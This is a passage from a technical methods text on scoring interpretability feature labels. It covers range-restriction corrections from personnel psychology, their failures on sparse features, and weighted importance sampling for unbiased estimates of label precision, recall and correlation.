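The formula also works when $u$ is above 1, but then it lowers the score. An equal mixture of top-1% and random inputs has a $u$ of 1.52 and raises a correlation of 0.50 to 0.66, which Case 2 corrects back to 0.50. Researchers seem much less eager to correct in this direction. Carretta and Ree (2021), in *Correction for Range Restriction*, report that Preacher and colleagues thought the formulas suitable for extreme groups but found no examples of their use there. *Predictive validities* (2009), a critique of admissions testing,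 criticizes a consistent preference for corrections that raise a score over corrections that lower it. Samples that combine top and random inputs are common in label testing, so applying Case 2 consistently would often lower published scores.

### The cost in sampling error

A corrected correlation is less biased if the assumptions hold, but it has a larger standard error. Brown and colleagues remark that "one does not get something for nothing". A small error in $r$ becomes an error in $R$ that is larger by a factor of

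$$\frac{dR}{dr} = \frac{u^2}{\left(r^2 + u^2(1-r^2)\right)^{3/2}},$$

which is about 2.2 in the top-1% example. The textbook chapter *Indirect Selection* gives a simpler rule, which is to multiply the standard error by $R/r$. Here that would be 2.8. The simpler rule is too pessimistic in this case because it treats the correction factor as fixed, although the factor itself changes with $r$.

Suppose a researcher tests a label on 100 tokens from the top 1% and finds a correlation of 0.177. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.36. Correcting both ends for range restriction gives an interval from −0.07 to 0.78, which is compatible with a useless label and with a very good one. If the researcher had instead tested 100 random tokens and found a correlation of 0.50, the interval would have been 0.34 to 0.63. Matching that precision would take about 800 top-1% tokens.

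The correction also cannot make an inconclusive result conclusive. It leaves a score of zero unchanged, so an interval that includes zero before correction still includes it afterwards.

### Selecting passages and scoring tokens

Case 2 assumes that the researcher chose each token by its own activation. If the researcher chose whole passages by their peak activation, as is usual in simulation tests, the peak is a third variable, $z$. This is indirect selection, and Thorndike's Case 3 is the formula designed for it:

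$$R_{xy} = \frac{r_{xy} + r_{xz}\,r_{yz}\,(U_z^2-1)}{\sqrt{\left[1+r_{xz}^2(U_z^2-1)\right]\left[1+r_{yz}^2(U_z^2-1)\right]}}.$$

Here $x$ is a token's activation, $y$ is its simulated activation, and $U_z$ is the standard deviation of $z$ in the population divided by that in the sample. In an example from Brown and colleagues, $r_{xy}$ and $r_{yz}$ are both 0.30, $r_{xz}$ is 0.50, and selection has halved the standard deviation of $z$. The corrected correlation between $x$ and $y$ is 0.50.

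All three correlations on the right have to come from the selected sample. In hiring, the correlation between $x$ and $z$ is sometimes available for all applicants, and Brown and colleagues warn that using that value overcorrects. Label testers could easily make this mistake, since they have activations and peaks for the whole corpus. In the example, the mistake would raise the result from 0.50 to 0.53.

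Employers, who seldom have a record of everything they selected on, can rarely use Case 3. A researcher who selects passages has $z$ for every passage, but Case 3 also assumes straight-line relations and constant scatter among all three variables, and peaks and tokens don't behave like that. Under those assumptions, selection on $z$ changes the spread of $x$ by

$$u_x = \sqrt{1 + \rho_{xz}^2\,(u_z^2 - 1)},$$

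where $\rho_{xz}$ is the population correlation between $x$ and $z$, and $u_z$ and $u_x$ are their spread ratios. Take a feature that is active on one token in 1,000 and never on two tokens in the same 64-token passage, and treat tokens and peaks as simply on or off. The correlation between a token's activation and its passage's peak is then 0.12. If the researcher tests only active passages, the peak no longer varies, so $u_z$ is 0 and the formula gives a $u_x$ of 0.99, a tiny restriction. The real $u_x$ is 3.9. The formula fails because tokens in inactive passages do not vary at all, and testing only active passages removes them.

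In 2006, John Hunter, Frank Schmidt and Huy Le proposed a correction for indirect selection that needs no data on $z$. As Le and Schmidt explain, the method first estimates how much selection narrowed the spread of true scores on $x$ (the scores without measurement error). It then corrects the observed correlation for measurement error in both variables and applies Case 2 to the true scores. The method assumes that $z$ is related to $y$ only through $x$. In hiring, this would mean that whatever got people hired predicts their performance only to the extent that the new test measures it.

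Psychologists disagree about how much this assumption matters. Le and Schmidt simulated violations of it and found the new method still more accurate than applying Case 2 to the observed scores. *Revisiting Case IV* (2013), which uses another name for the same correction, argues that the assumption is untestable, may be hard to meet, and causes more bias than earlier simulations detected. Beatty, Barratt and colleagues (2014), in *Testing the Generalizability of Indirect Range Restriction Corrections*, also prefer the method to Case 2, but they attribute its advantage to the likely violation of another of its assumptions. Carretta and Ree write that work on the method has nearly stopped.

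For feature labels, the method reduces to Case 2 with the measured $u_x$, plus an optional adjustment for an inconsistent scorer, because a computer records each activation without measurement error and the true score therefore equals the observed score. The assumption about $z$ remains, but here a researcher can test it. Among tokens with zero activation, the label should fit equally often whether or not the passage has a high peak. A label that names a topic will probably fail this test. If the label fits one inactive token in every top passage and 0.15% of inactive tokens elsewhere, its false positive rate is ten times higher near a strong activation, a difference that no value of $u_x$ accounts for.

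A wrong assumption about indirect selection can matter even for well-behaved data. *Indirect Selection* returns to the 668 people who took both the SAT and the ACT and keeps only those with a verbal SAT score above 600. Their mathematics SAT and ACT scores correlate at 0.49, compared with 0.61 in the full group. The corrected value is 0.57 if selection affected ACT scores only through the mathematics score, and 0.69 if it affected both scores directly. The true value lies between the two, and someone with data on only the selected group would have to choose between them on theoretical grounds.

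### The dispute over overcorrection

All these formulas require a figure for how much selection changed the spread. Personnel researchers often lack that figure, and a dispute about what to use in its place has changed the field's estimates of how well its tests work.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022) that researchers had been overcorrecting for decades. Meta-analysts knew the spread ratio for only a few studies, mostly ones in which employers had used the test to choose among applicants. They applied the average of those ratios to every study, including those that tested existing employees hired on some other basis. Hiring on another basis restricts the test's range much less. If a firm hires the top half of applicants on an interview that correlates 0.5 with a test, the spread ratio is 0.60 for the interview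 and 0.92 for the test.

A European meta-analysis of cognitive ability tests covered 120 studies but had spread ratios for only 20. Its corrections for range restriction and for unreliable performance ratings raised the average correlation with job performance from 0.29 to 0.62, although 78% of the studies had tested existing employees. Sackett and colleagues revised the estimates for many selection methods, often lowering them by 0.10 to 0.20. They preferred not to correct where they lacked a credible spread ratio, because they considered a slight underestimate better than a large overestimate.

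*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) challenged the case against correcting studies of existing employees and described settings in which restriction would be substantial. Sackett, Berry and colleagues replied in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* (2023) that such settings are uncommon and that they do endorse correction when the necessary information is available. Deniz Ones and Chockalingam Viswesvaran also objected, citing evidence that tests predict performance about equally well in studies of applicants and of employees, which would suggest similar restriction in both. In *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues cited an older meta-analysis in which the average correlation was 0.34 for existing employees, 0.30 for applicants whose employer had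 not used the test, and 0.26 for applicants whose employer had.

Much of the argument concerns the spread ratio for a large set of American government studies of a cognitive test. Hunter's 1983 estimate was 0.67. Sackett and colleagues get 0.86 from a later reanalysis of the same studies, and about 0.94 from a newer set. Case 2 corrects an observed correlation of 0.25 to 0.36, 0.29 or 0.26, depending on which ratio is right.

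A researcher who tests labels can avoid this dispute, because the activations for the whole corpus are already on disk and $u$ takes one line of code to compute. Sackett and colleagues advise correcting if the spread information is available and not otherwise, which seems to favour correction here. But their argument is about the missing ratio, and having the ratio doesn't make the formula's other assumptions true.

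The dispute is more relevant to readers of published scores, who may have a feature's correlation but not its $u$. Using another feature's $u$ repeats the meta-analysts' error. Suppose the test uses 64-token passages with one active token in each. Then $u$ is 3.9 for a feature active on 0.1% of tokens and 1.25 for one active on 1%. If the second feature's label scores 0.66, Case 2 gives a corrected score of 0.58 with that feature's own $u$ and 0.22 with the first feature's.

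In *Correcting for Restriction of Range in Both X and Y*, Alexander, Hanges and Alliger estimate the missing spread from the selected sample. They divide the sample's variance by the squared distance between its mean and its lowest value. For a normal distribution, this ratio indicates where the cut-off was. The method is strictly valid only for normally distributed data, and it fails completely for an exponential distribution, because the ratio equals 1 wherever the cut-off lies. The top activations of a feature with an exponential tail therefore contain no information about how much of the range is missing.

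### Testing the assumptions on feature data

Carretta and Ree list the proper and improper uses of six correction procedures, and they class using any of the six on non-linear relationships as improper. *Predictive validities* argues that researchers rarely test the assumptions behind a correction, and that corrected values can't be trusted until they do.

Choosing individual tokens by activation fully satisfies the condition that selection depends on $x$ alone, unless the researcher also discards some tokens because of their content, such as duplicates or text in other languages.

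Straight-line relations and constant scatter are another matter. Gross and Fleischman combine them in one index. Let $b$ be the slope of the best-fitting line in the population and $s_e$ the standard deviation of the scatter around it, and let $b_s$ and $s_{es}$ be the same quantities in the selected sample. If

$$W = \frac{b_s}{b}\cdot\frac{s_e}{s_{es}},$$

then the ratio of signal to noise that Case 2 recovers is $W$ times the true one. The correction is exact when $W$ is 1, too low when $W$ is smaller and too high when it is larger. A change in slope can offset a change in scatter and leave $W$ near 1, but Gross and Fleischman warn that this is hard to predict.

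The next table applies Case 2 to invented examples, so each label's correlation over the whole corpus is known. The sparse feature is the one used earlier, with 1,000 active tokens in a million. Its usual label fits 95 of the 100 strongest activations, 250 of the other 900 active tokens, and 1,500 of the inactive tokens.

| Activations and label | Test sample | $u$ | Score in the sample | After Case 2 | True value |
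|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, straight-line relation | Top 1% of tokens | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Normal, label fits only the top 0.1% | Top 1% of tokens | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Sparse, usual label | 100 strongest tokens | 22 | About 0 | About 0 | 0.26 |
| Sparse, label fits only the 20 strongest | 100 strongest tokens | 22 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| Sparse, usual label, on/off | All tokens in 100 top passages | 3.9 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
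| Sparse, usual label, on/off | 100 strongest tokens and 100 random ones | 16 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Sparse, label fits 95% of all active tokens, on/off | 100 strongest tokens and 100 random ones | 16 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.61 |

The correction is exact in the first row, where its assumptions hold. In the other six rows, it brings the score closer to the true value twice, moves it further away three times and makes no difference once.

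In the second row, the label starts to fit only near the top of the range, and the relation between activation and fit is steep within the top 1% of tokens. Case 2 assumes the relation is equally steep everywhere, so it raises a score that is already almost seven times too high. The fourth row has the same kind of label on a sparse feature, where the top tokens vary more than the corpus does, so the correction lowers the score too far.

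In the last two rows, the problem is that the scatter is much larger among active tokens than among inactive ones. Half of the sample is active but almost none of the corpus is, so the sample has much more scatter than the corpus. Case 2 applies the sample's scatter to the corpus, which makes the label look much noisier than it is. The slope is not a problem, because an on/off activation has only two values and a line always fits two points exactly.

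The usual label still gets 0.19, close to its true 0.25, because a second error happens to offset the first. The sample contains the strongest activations, which inflates the score because this label fits them far better than the rest. A label that fit 95% of all active tokens would look the same in this sample and get the same corrected score, although its true correlation would be 0.61.

### How the correction performs on real test scores

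Real data from education suggest that such failures are possible outside invented examples, though usually less extreme. Gross and Fleischman used achievement and aptitude scores from 913 schoolchildren to build six data sets, each with one variable to predict and two that could be used to select children. No data set had both a straight-line relation and constant scatter. They then selected children in five ways, ranging from using only the first selection variable to using only the second, and kept between 20% and 90% of the group. Since they had everyone's scores, they could compare each corrected correlation with the true one.

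When selection did not depend on the first variable alone, the error was at most 14% with 90% of the children kept, 21% with 80% kept, and 37% with 70% kept. A label test that keeps one token in a thousand is far more selective than any case in the study.

The corrected correlation was still consistently more accurate than the uncorrected one in five of the six data sets. In the sixth, the slope became steeper at high scores while the scatter shrank. Both changes push $W$ above 1 when selection favours high scores, and the corrected values were large overestimates. The uncorrected correlations were too low, but they were closer to the true values in nearly every case.

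The slope steepens in this way when a label fits only strong activations, as in the second row of the table, and flattens at the top when a label fits nearly all strong activations. In the two of the six data sets where the slope flattened and the scatter shrank, the corrected values were too low but better than the uncorrected ones. So for a neuron with roughly normal activations, whether Case 2 helps depends on the shape of a curve that testing only the top activations leaves mostly unobserved.

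Other evidence is more favourable to correction. Carretta and Ree cite a 1994 study by Held and Foley that kept between 100% and 10% of a group by aptitude score. The corrected correlations were always closer to the unrestricted ones than the uncorrected correlations were. Alexander and colleagues cite a 1983 review by Robert Linn, which found corrected values generally less biased even when various assumptions failed. Carretta and Ree also quote a 1976 verdict on the formulas, that "the safest recourse is to not use them", but they reject it.

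Correction seems justified for aptitude tests, since it helped in most of the comparisons, including those of Gross and Fleischman. This evidence does not apply to sparse features. Test scores spread fairly smoothly over their range, and a person just below the cut-off resembles one just above it. A sparse feature is exactly zero on nearly every token, and the label may behave very differently on those tokens than on tokens where the feature is active.

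### Two features that top examples cannot tell apart

A better formula would not solve this problem. Suppose two features have identical activations and are active on 100 of 100,000 inputs. Their labels differ, but both fit the same 95 active inputs. The first label fits no other inputs, while the second also fits 5,000 inactive ones.

| Score | First label | Second label |
|---|---|---|
| Match rate on the 100 active inputs | 0.95 | 0.95 |
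| Precision | 1 | 0.02 |
| On/off correlation | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| F1 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Intersection over union | 0.95 | 0.02 |

The correlations follow from the formula for two yes-or-no variables, with $N$ = 100,000, $A$ = 100 and $T$ = 95. The number of inputs that the label fits, $F$, is 95 for the first label and 5,095 for the second:

$$\frac{100{,}000 \times 95 - 100 \times 95}{\sqrt{100 \times 99{,}900 \times 95 \times 99{,}905}} = 0.97, \qquad \frac{100{,}000 \times 95 - 100 \times 5{,}095}{\sqrt{100 \times 99{,}900 \times 5{,}095 \times 94{,}905}} = 0.13.$$

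A test on the 100 active inputs produces the same verdicts for both labels, so any correction based on those verdicts must give both labels the same estimate. The true values are 0.85 apart, so that estimate is wrong by at least 0.42 for one of the labels. Adding the spread ratio $u$ doesn't help, because the features have the same activations on all 100,000 inputs and therefore the same $u$. Nor is it possible to test more active inputs, since the test already covers all of them.

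The possible correlations extend beyond those of these two labels. A label that fitted the same 95 active inputs and every inactive one would have a correlation of −0.22, so a top-only test of this feature leaves the correlation anywhere between −0.22 and 0.97. Case 2 can produce a single number only by assuming how the label behaves on inactive inputs, and where that number falls in the range depends on the assumption.

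No formula can recover a score from top examples if the score depends on how the label applies to inactive inputs. That includes the five scores that Oikarinen and colleagues found passed both of their tests for labels that are too narrow or too broad: correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, F1 and intersection over union.

For precision, the missing quantity is easy to identify. If $m$ is the match rate on all $A$ active inputs, then

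$$\text{precision} = \frac{mA}{F}.$$

The match rate gives the numerator of precision. The denominator, $F$, is the number of inputs in the corpus that the label fits, and all but 95 of those could be inactive. Someone who learns $F$ from another source can compute precision exactly. For a label such as "Arabic script", which a short program can check, counting $F$ over a whole corpus takes almost no work. For other labels, a judge has to look at some inactive inputs. A judge would need only a few to tell these two labels apart, because the second fits 5% of the inactive inputs, and a random sample of 60 would include at least one false positive 95% of the time.

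### When a correction is defensible

Case 2 is reasonable for a label if the score is a correlation, the researcher chose individual tokens by activation, and $u$ comes from the same feature and corpus as the score. The simulated activation must also rise roughly linearly with the actual activation over the whole range, with similar scatter throughout. Some neurons that take a graded value on every token may meet this requirement, but a sparse feature almost never will if the population includes tokens where its activation is zero.

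Leaving out the zeros makes the assumptions more plausible. A researcher might have simulation scores for the stronger half of a feature's active tokens and want the correlation over all its active tokens. The relation between activation and simulated activation could well be close to linear across those tokens. A plot of the tested tokens would show whether it bends within their range but not below it, so the researcher would still need a few weaker examples. The corrected correlation would also exclude inactive tokens, so it wouldn't measure false positives there.

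A formal rule for declining to correct would help, because people are tempted to correct only when they like the result. *Measured or Real* (2026) offers one for a related problem, correlations weakened by measurement error. Its algorithm tests whether each variable's reliability differs detectably from zero. If either variable fails, it returns the uncorrected correlation, flagged "DECLINED". If both pass, it corrects using upper confidence limits for the reliabilities, which errs towards a smaller correction. It also checks whether the noise changes with the average level of the variable. A similar rule for range restriction could compare the slope and scatter in the lower and upper halves of the tested activations and decline to correct if they differ. This would catch many cases where correction fails, but not those in which the relation changes outside the tested range.

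In 1981, Linn and two colleagues analysed more than 700 validity studies and recommended reporting corrected correlations alongside the uncorrected ones. For a label, the researcher should also report the confidence interval after correction, the range of activations tested, and $u$, so that a reader can undo or replace the correction. If the researcher can still run the scorer, however, testing even a modest number of inputs from the untested range is better than applying the formula, because the results supply information that Case 2 has to assume.

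## Drawing a sample that gives an unbiased estimate

Correction formulas depend on an assumption about how a label behaves on untested inputs. A researcher who can still choose the test inputs can avoid this assumption by fixing every input's chance of selection beforehand and weighting the results to undo any imbalance. The sample can then contain a far larger share of strong activations than the corpus does. Pollsters use the same method when they interview extra members of a small group and give each member's answers less weight.

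### Four requirements

A sample supports an estimate for a whole population if it meets four conditions, in this order:

1. The researcher defines the population (the choice among targets comes before any sampling) and records the feature's activation on all of it.
2. Every input in the population has a known, nonzero chance of selection.
3. Each sampled input gets a sampling weight, which is one divided by its chance of selection.
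4. Whoever judges whether the label fits an input does so without seeing the activation.

An input with a one-in-a-thousand chance of selection is weighted to represent a thousand inputs. Top-only sampling gives inputs below the cut-off no chance of selection, so weighting cannot correct for their absence. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020), a paper on testing classifiers for rare categories, allows one exception: an input may have no chance of selection if it cannot affect the score. A sample used to estimate recall can therefore leave out inactive inputs, but one used to estimate precision or correlation cannot.

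The fourth condition is that the judge's mistakes do not depend on the activation. Suppose a judge is unsure about one active token in ten and decides those cases in the label's favor whenever the activation is high. Measured recall could then rise by as much as 0.1, and the error would not show up in the weights. Asking "is this concept present?" is safer than asking "is the feature active here?", because the judge can answer the first question from the input alone. The order of the inputs should also not indicate which ones are active. EleutherAI shuffles active and inactive examples together and shows the scorer five at a time.

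### Weighted versions of the scores

Let $q_i$ be the chance that input $i$ enters the sample $S$, and let $w_i = 1/q_i$ be its weight. For any quantity $h_i$, the estimated mean over a population of $N$ inputs is

$$\hat\mu_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S} w_i h_i.$$

Input $i$ enters the sample with probability $q_i$ and then contributes $h_i/q_i$, so on average it contributes $h_i$, as it would if the researcher had tested every input. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that its average over all the samples the procedure could draw equals the true mean.

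The other scores are built from sums of this kind. Let $B_i$ be 1 if the feature is active on input $i$ and $L_i$ be 1 if the label fits, with both 0 otherwise. Then

$$\widehat{\text{precision}} = \frac{\sum_S w_i B_i L_i}{\sum_S w_i L_i}, \qquad \widehat{\text{recall}} = \frac{\sum_S w_i B_i L_i}{\sum_S w_i B_i}.$$

For an activation $a_i$ and a simulated activation $y_i$, with weighted means $\bar a_w = \sum_S w_i a_i / \sum_S w_i$ and $\bar y_w$ defined likewise, the correlation is

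$$\hat r = \frac{\sum_S w_i (a_i - \bar a_w)(y_i - \bar y_w)}{\sqrt{\sum_S w_i (a_i - \bar a_w)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_S w_i (y_i - \bar y_w)^2}}.$$

The researcher doesn't need to estimate some of these sums, because the number of active inputs and the mean and spread of the activations can be calculated exactly from the activations already collected.

Estimates of precision, recall and correlation are not exactly unbiased, even with perfect weights, because a fraction can be wrong on average even when its numerator and denominator are each right on average. Marchant and Rubinstein show that this bias occurs in general for scores that combine several averages non-linearly, including F1 and the on/off correlation, which they call the Matthews correlation coefficient. They also prove that the estimates are consistent, meaning they converge to the true value as the sample grows. The bias can still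 be serious in a small sample.

Weights also work when passages are selected but tokens are scored, a case that the correction for indirect selection could not handle. Each token has the same chance of selection as its passage, whatever the token's own activation, so all tokens in a passage have the same weight. Suppose the million tokens are divided into passages of 64 tokens, giving 1,000 active passages and 14,625 inactive ones. If 50 of each are drawn, each token from an active passage has a weight of 20, and each token from an inactive passage has a weight of about 293.

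Reweighting an old top-and-random test helps little, however. If the five strongest excerpts out of 60,000 are always in the test, each has a weight of 1, while each of the five random excerpts has a weight of about 12,000. The weighted score then depends almost entirely on the 320 tokens in the random excerpts, and a feature that is active on one token in a thousand will usually be active on none of them.

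### The cost of uniform sampling

Uniform sampling meets the first three conditions without any arithmetic, because all the weights are equal. But at a base rate of 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 tokens contains one active token on average, and 37% of such samples contain none.

Marchant and Rubinstein work out how the cost grows. Let $w$ be the standard error that the researcher wants, meaning the typical size of the sampling error. Estimating a classifier's accuracy $G$ takes about $G(1-G)/w^2$ judgments, however rare the category is. Estimating its recall $R$ takes about

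$$\frac{R(1-R)}{w^2\,\varepsilon}$$

judgments, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of inputs in the rare category. For a recall of 0.345, a standard error of 0.04 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001, that is about 141,000.

In their setting, nobody knows which inputs belong to the rare category until someone has paid to find out. In label testing, by contrast, the activations are free, so a researcher can estimate recall by sampling the active tokens directly. Finding out where the label fits costs money, which makes precision the expensive score to estimate. By the same formula, with $\varepsilon$ now the share of tokens that the label fits, estimating a precision of 0.19 with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 33,000 uniformly drawn tokens when the label fits 1,845 tokens in a million.

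### Bands of activation

Drawing from bands guarantees enough active tokens, but the resulting estimate can still be biased. In the million-token example, the label fits 95 of the 100 high activations, 250 of the 900 other active tokens and 1,500 of the 999,000 inactive ones. If a researcher draws 50 tokens from each of these three bands and ignores the weights, the label fits about 61 of the 100 active tokens in the sample. Recall then appears to be 0.61 instead of 0.345, because the high band supplies half of the active tokens in the sample but only a tenth of those in the corpus.

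Dividing the active inputs into equal tenths avoids this error, but the inactive inputs still need a much larger weight. If a feature is active on 1,000 passages in a million, each active passage in EleutherAI's test set of 50 active and 20 inactive passages has a weight of 20, and each inactive passage has a weight of 49,950.

Now take a sample of 1,000 tokens that puts most of the effort into the inactive band:

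| Band | Tokens in corpus | Tokens sampled | Weight | Sampled tokens that the label fits, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High activations | 100 | 50 | 2 | 47.5 |
| Other active | 900 | 100 | 9 | 27.8 |
| Inactive | 999,000 | 850 | 1,175 | 1.3 |

Without the weights, this sample gives a recall of 0.50, a precision of 0.98 and an on/off correlation of 0.67. The weights remove the bias in recall. The estimated number of true positives is 2 × 47.5 + 9 × 27.8, or 345, and the standard error of recall is just under 0.04. The 150 active tokens therefore estimate recall as precisely as at least 141,000 uniformly drawn tokens would if the researcher could not see the activations.

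Precision is another matter, because the estimate of the false positives rests on about one sampled token. Each inactive token that the label fits adds 1,175 to the estimated count, and the true count is 1,500. With recall held at its true value, the possible results are:

| Inactive tokens in the sample that the label fits | Chance | Estimated precision | Estimated on/off correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
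| 0 | 28% | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 36% | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 23% | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| 3 or more | 14% | 0.09 or less | 0.17 or less |

The true values are 0.19 and 0.25, and no row contains either. The precision estimates average about 0.40, more than double the true value, although the estimated number of false positives is exactly right on average. Judging ten times as many inactive tokens would bring the average precision estimate down to about 0.20.

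A confidence interval shows this weakness. If the label fits none of the 850 inactive tokens, it could still fit up to 0.35% of the inactive band at the 95% confidence limit, or about 3,500 tokens. The researcher could then honestly report only that precision is somewhere between 0.09 and 1. To see 30 false positives, the researcher would have to judge about 20,000 random inactive tokens.

Existing tests are often much smaller than this, and their scores depend heavily on chance. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* redrew the activating examples for the same features and measured how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features. For simulation, that share was indistinguishable from zero in one model and slightly negative in the other, so a feature's scores on two draws agreed no better than the scores of two different features. For detection, the share was 0.18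 and 0.07. In the smaller model, the draw accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores.

### Searching where the label is likely to fit

The inactive band is hard to sample because it contains a few tokens that resemble the label's concept and a vast number that don't. A classifier that uses little compute can separate the two groups. It might be a keyword search, a small language model or an embedding model (which measures how similar two texts are in meaning). It doesn't have to be accurate, because the real judge still decides every sampled case.

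Suppose that the label fits a share $s_g$ of the $N_g$ tokens in group $g$, and that the researcher judges $n_g$ of them. If $n_g$ is small relative to $N_g$, the variance of the estimated number of fits in that group is about

$$\frac{N_g^2\, s_g(1-s_g)}{n_g}.$$

For a fixed total number of judgments, the sum of these variances is smallest when

$$\frac{n_g}{N_g} \propto \sqrt{s_g(1-s_g)}.$$

The sampling rate in each group should therefore be roughly proportional to the square root of the share of inputs that the label fits, as long as that share is small. If the label fits a hundred times as often in one group as in another, the first group should be sampled at about ten times the rate of the second.

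Suppose the classifier in the example flags 5,000 inactive tokens, including 1,350 of the 1,500 false positives. The researcher keeps the total at 850 judgments but draws 425 flagged tokens, each weighted by about 12, and 425 unflagged tokens, each weighted by 2,339. The sample now contains about 115 false positives instead of one, and in most samples the estimated precision falls between about 0.16 and 0.25.

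The remaining trouble comes from what the classifier missed. In about 6% of samples, one of the unflagged tokens turns out to fit the label. It adds 2,339 to the count and drags the precision estimate down to about 0.09. A better split between the groups helps somewhat, and a more generous classifier helps more:

| Inactive tokens judged | Standard error of the estimated number of false positives |
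|---|---|
| 850 at random | 1,330 |
| 425 flagged, 425 unflagged | 600 |
| 131 flagged, 719 unflagged (the best split) | 490 |
| 425 flagged, 425 unflagged, with a classifier that flags 20,000 tokens and misses only 15 false positives | 310 |

The best split puts most of the judgments on tokens that look irrelevant. In the last row, the classifier flags four times as many tokens, most of them wrongly, but it misses very few relevant ones, so a loose keyword list is better than a strict one for this purpose.

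The researcher has to guess the shares $s_g$ before sampling. A bad guess makes the estimated count of false positives noisier but doesn't bias it, because every token still has a known chance of selection. Marchant and Rubinstein derive the best sampling chances for any score in their family. They judge a small batch, update their estimate of where the positives are, and use it to draw the next batch.

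They tried this on seven datasets, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. One task was to find matching product records, where roughly one pair in a thousand was a match. Uniform sampling had a mean squared error at least ten times that of the methods that oversample likely matches. Dividing the data into bands and sampling each in proportion to its size did no better than uniform sampling, so the gain comes from oversampling, not the bands. On a dataset with equal numbers of positive and negative tweets, uniform sampling was competitive. It will also be competitive for labels of features that are active on a large part of the corpus.

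### Generated texts and near misses

Some tests use a language model to write hard cases. *From Input to Output* does this both for texts that should activate the feature and for near misses that should not. Its input score is the harmonic mean of the share of the first kind that activate the feature and the share of near misses that do not. Liu and colleagues report an input score of 91.4% for their agent's labels.

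Precision measured on generated texts can't be converted into precision on a corpus, because a generated text has no chance of being drawn from the corpus and therefore has no sampling weight. On the invented corpus, the label "the word 'stop'" has a precision of 0.25 for the feature that is active only after "don't" or "won't". A language model asked for sentences containing "stop" might write "don't stop" in half of them, and the measured precision would be 0.5. A different prompt could produce 0.1 or 0.9. Generated texts do show the kinds of error in a label, and they can be used to test a concept that is missing from the corpus.

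The researcher can, however, count near misses taken from a corpus, because the recorded activations show how many inactive examples activate a similar feature. If there are 5,000 and the researcher draws 50 at random, each one represents 100. The researcher can then treat the near misses as a group, like the classifier's flagged tokens, and complete the sample with a random draw from the remaining inactive inputs.

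Generated texts can be used in the same way. If they show that a label for scientists' names fails on physicists' names, the researcher can search the corpus for those names, count the results and sample from them.

### Importance sampling with human raters

The fullest use of weighted sampling on feature labels so far is a study of neurons in image models. It appeared in 2025 as *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. The later version, *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR with larger experiments and different figures.

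The target is the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the label's concept over a dataset of 50,000 images. Subtract the mean from each variable and divide by its standard deviation, and call the results $\bar a_i$ and $\bar c_i$. The correlation is then the average of the products $\bar a_i \bar c_i$. Importance sampling draws each input with a chance that reflects how much it matters to such an average, and the variance is smallest when

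$$q^*(x_i) \propto |\bar a_i\,\bar c_i|.$$

This rule favours images that activate the neuron strongly and contain the concept. The raters have not yet said which images contain the concept, so a cheap model called SigLIP, which scores how well a text matches an image, makes a preliminary guess. The final rule mixes the guided chances with uniform ones:

$$q(x) = 0.8\,q^{\text{SigLIP}}(x) + 0.2\,p(x),$$

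where $p(x)$ is the uniform chance. Each sampled image gets the weight $p(x)/q(x)$. The uniform part ensures that this weight never exceeds 5, so no single image can count for more than five times what it would in a uniform sample of the same size. The paper calls the resulting correlation unbiased. Strictly it is consistent, because the spread of $c$ also has to come from the sample.

The two versions of the study differ considerably:

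| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in images needed, compared with uniform sampling | about 30-fold | about 13-fold |
| Further reduction from pooling ratings | about 5-fold | about 3-fold |
| Combined reduction in cost | about 150-fold | about 40-fold |
| Error rate of a single rater | 13% | 23% |
| Images and raters per label | 90 and 2 | 180 and 3 |
| Cost per label | $0.72 | $2.16 |
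| Total cost for 1,000 labels | $720 | $2,160 |
| Estimated cost without the two methods | $108,000 | about $90,000 |

The 2026 figures are the better guide because they come from a broader validation study, in which Mechanical Turk workers rated 600 images for each of ten neurons, with nine workers per image. In the earlier study, nine workers rated each of 300 images, for only five neurons with clear concepts. Its 30-fold saving and 13% error rate were too optimistic for the broader set.

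The guide helps more when it recognises the concept well. With 180 images per neuron and no rater error, guided sampling cut the average relative error from 68% to 9% for neurons whose concepts SigLIP recognised almost perfectly. For concepts that SigLIP recognised little better than chance, the error was 27% with either method.

If no low-compute guide is available, Oikarinen and colleagues suggest in the 2025 version sampling by activation alone, with probability proportional to $\bar a_i^2$ plus a small constant. They found this worse than using SigLIP but much better than uniform sampling.

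These results come from neurons that respond at least somewhat to most images, and the fallback would work badly for a sparse feature. For the one-in-a-thousand feature with exponentially distributed activations, inactive tokens make up 99.9% of the corpus but only 0.05% of the sum of $\bar a_i^2$. Even with a fifth of the draws uniform, 1,000 draws would include about 200 inactive tokens, of which on average 0.3 would be false positives. The guided rule has a milder form of the same problem, since even with perfect guidance 1,000 draws would include only about three false positives. The rule minimises the error in the average product as if the spread of $\bar c$ were already known, but for a sparse feature that spread depends largely on how many inactive tokens the label fits. The square-root rule is designed to estimate that number directly, so it suits sparse features better.

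### Pooling noisy ratings

The second part of the saving comes from how the study combines ratings. Let $\eta$ be the chance that a rater gives the wrong answer and $\beta$ the chance, before any ratings, that the concept is present. If $k$ of $m$ raters say yes and their errors are independent, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the concept is present:

$$P = \frac{\beta\,(1-\eta)^k\,\eta^{m-k}}{\beta\,(1-\eta)^k\,\eta^{m-k} + (1-\beta)\,\eta^k\,(1-\eta)^{m-k}}.$$

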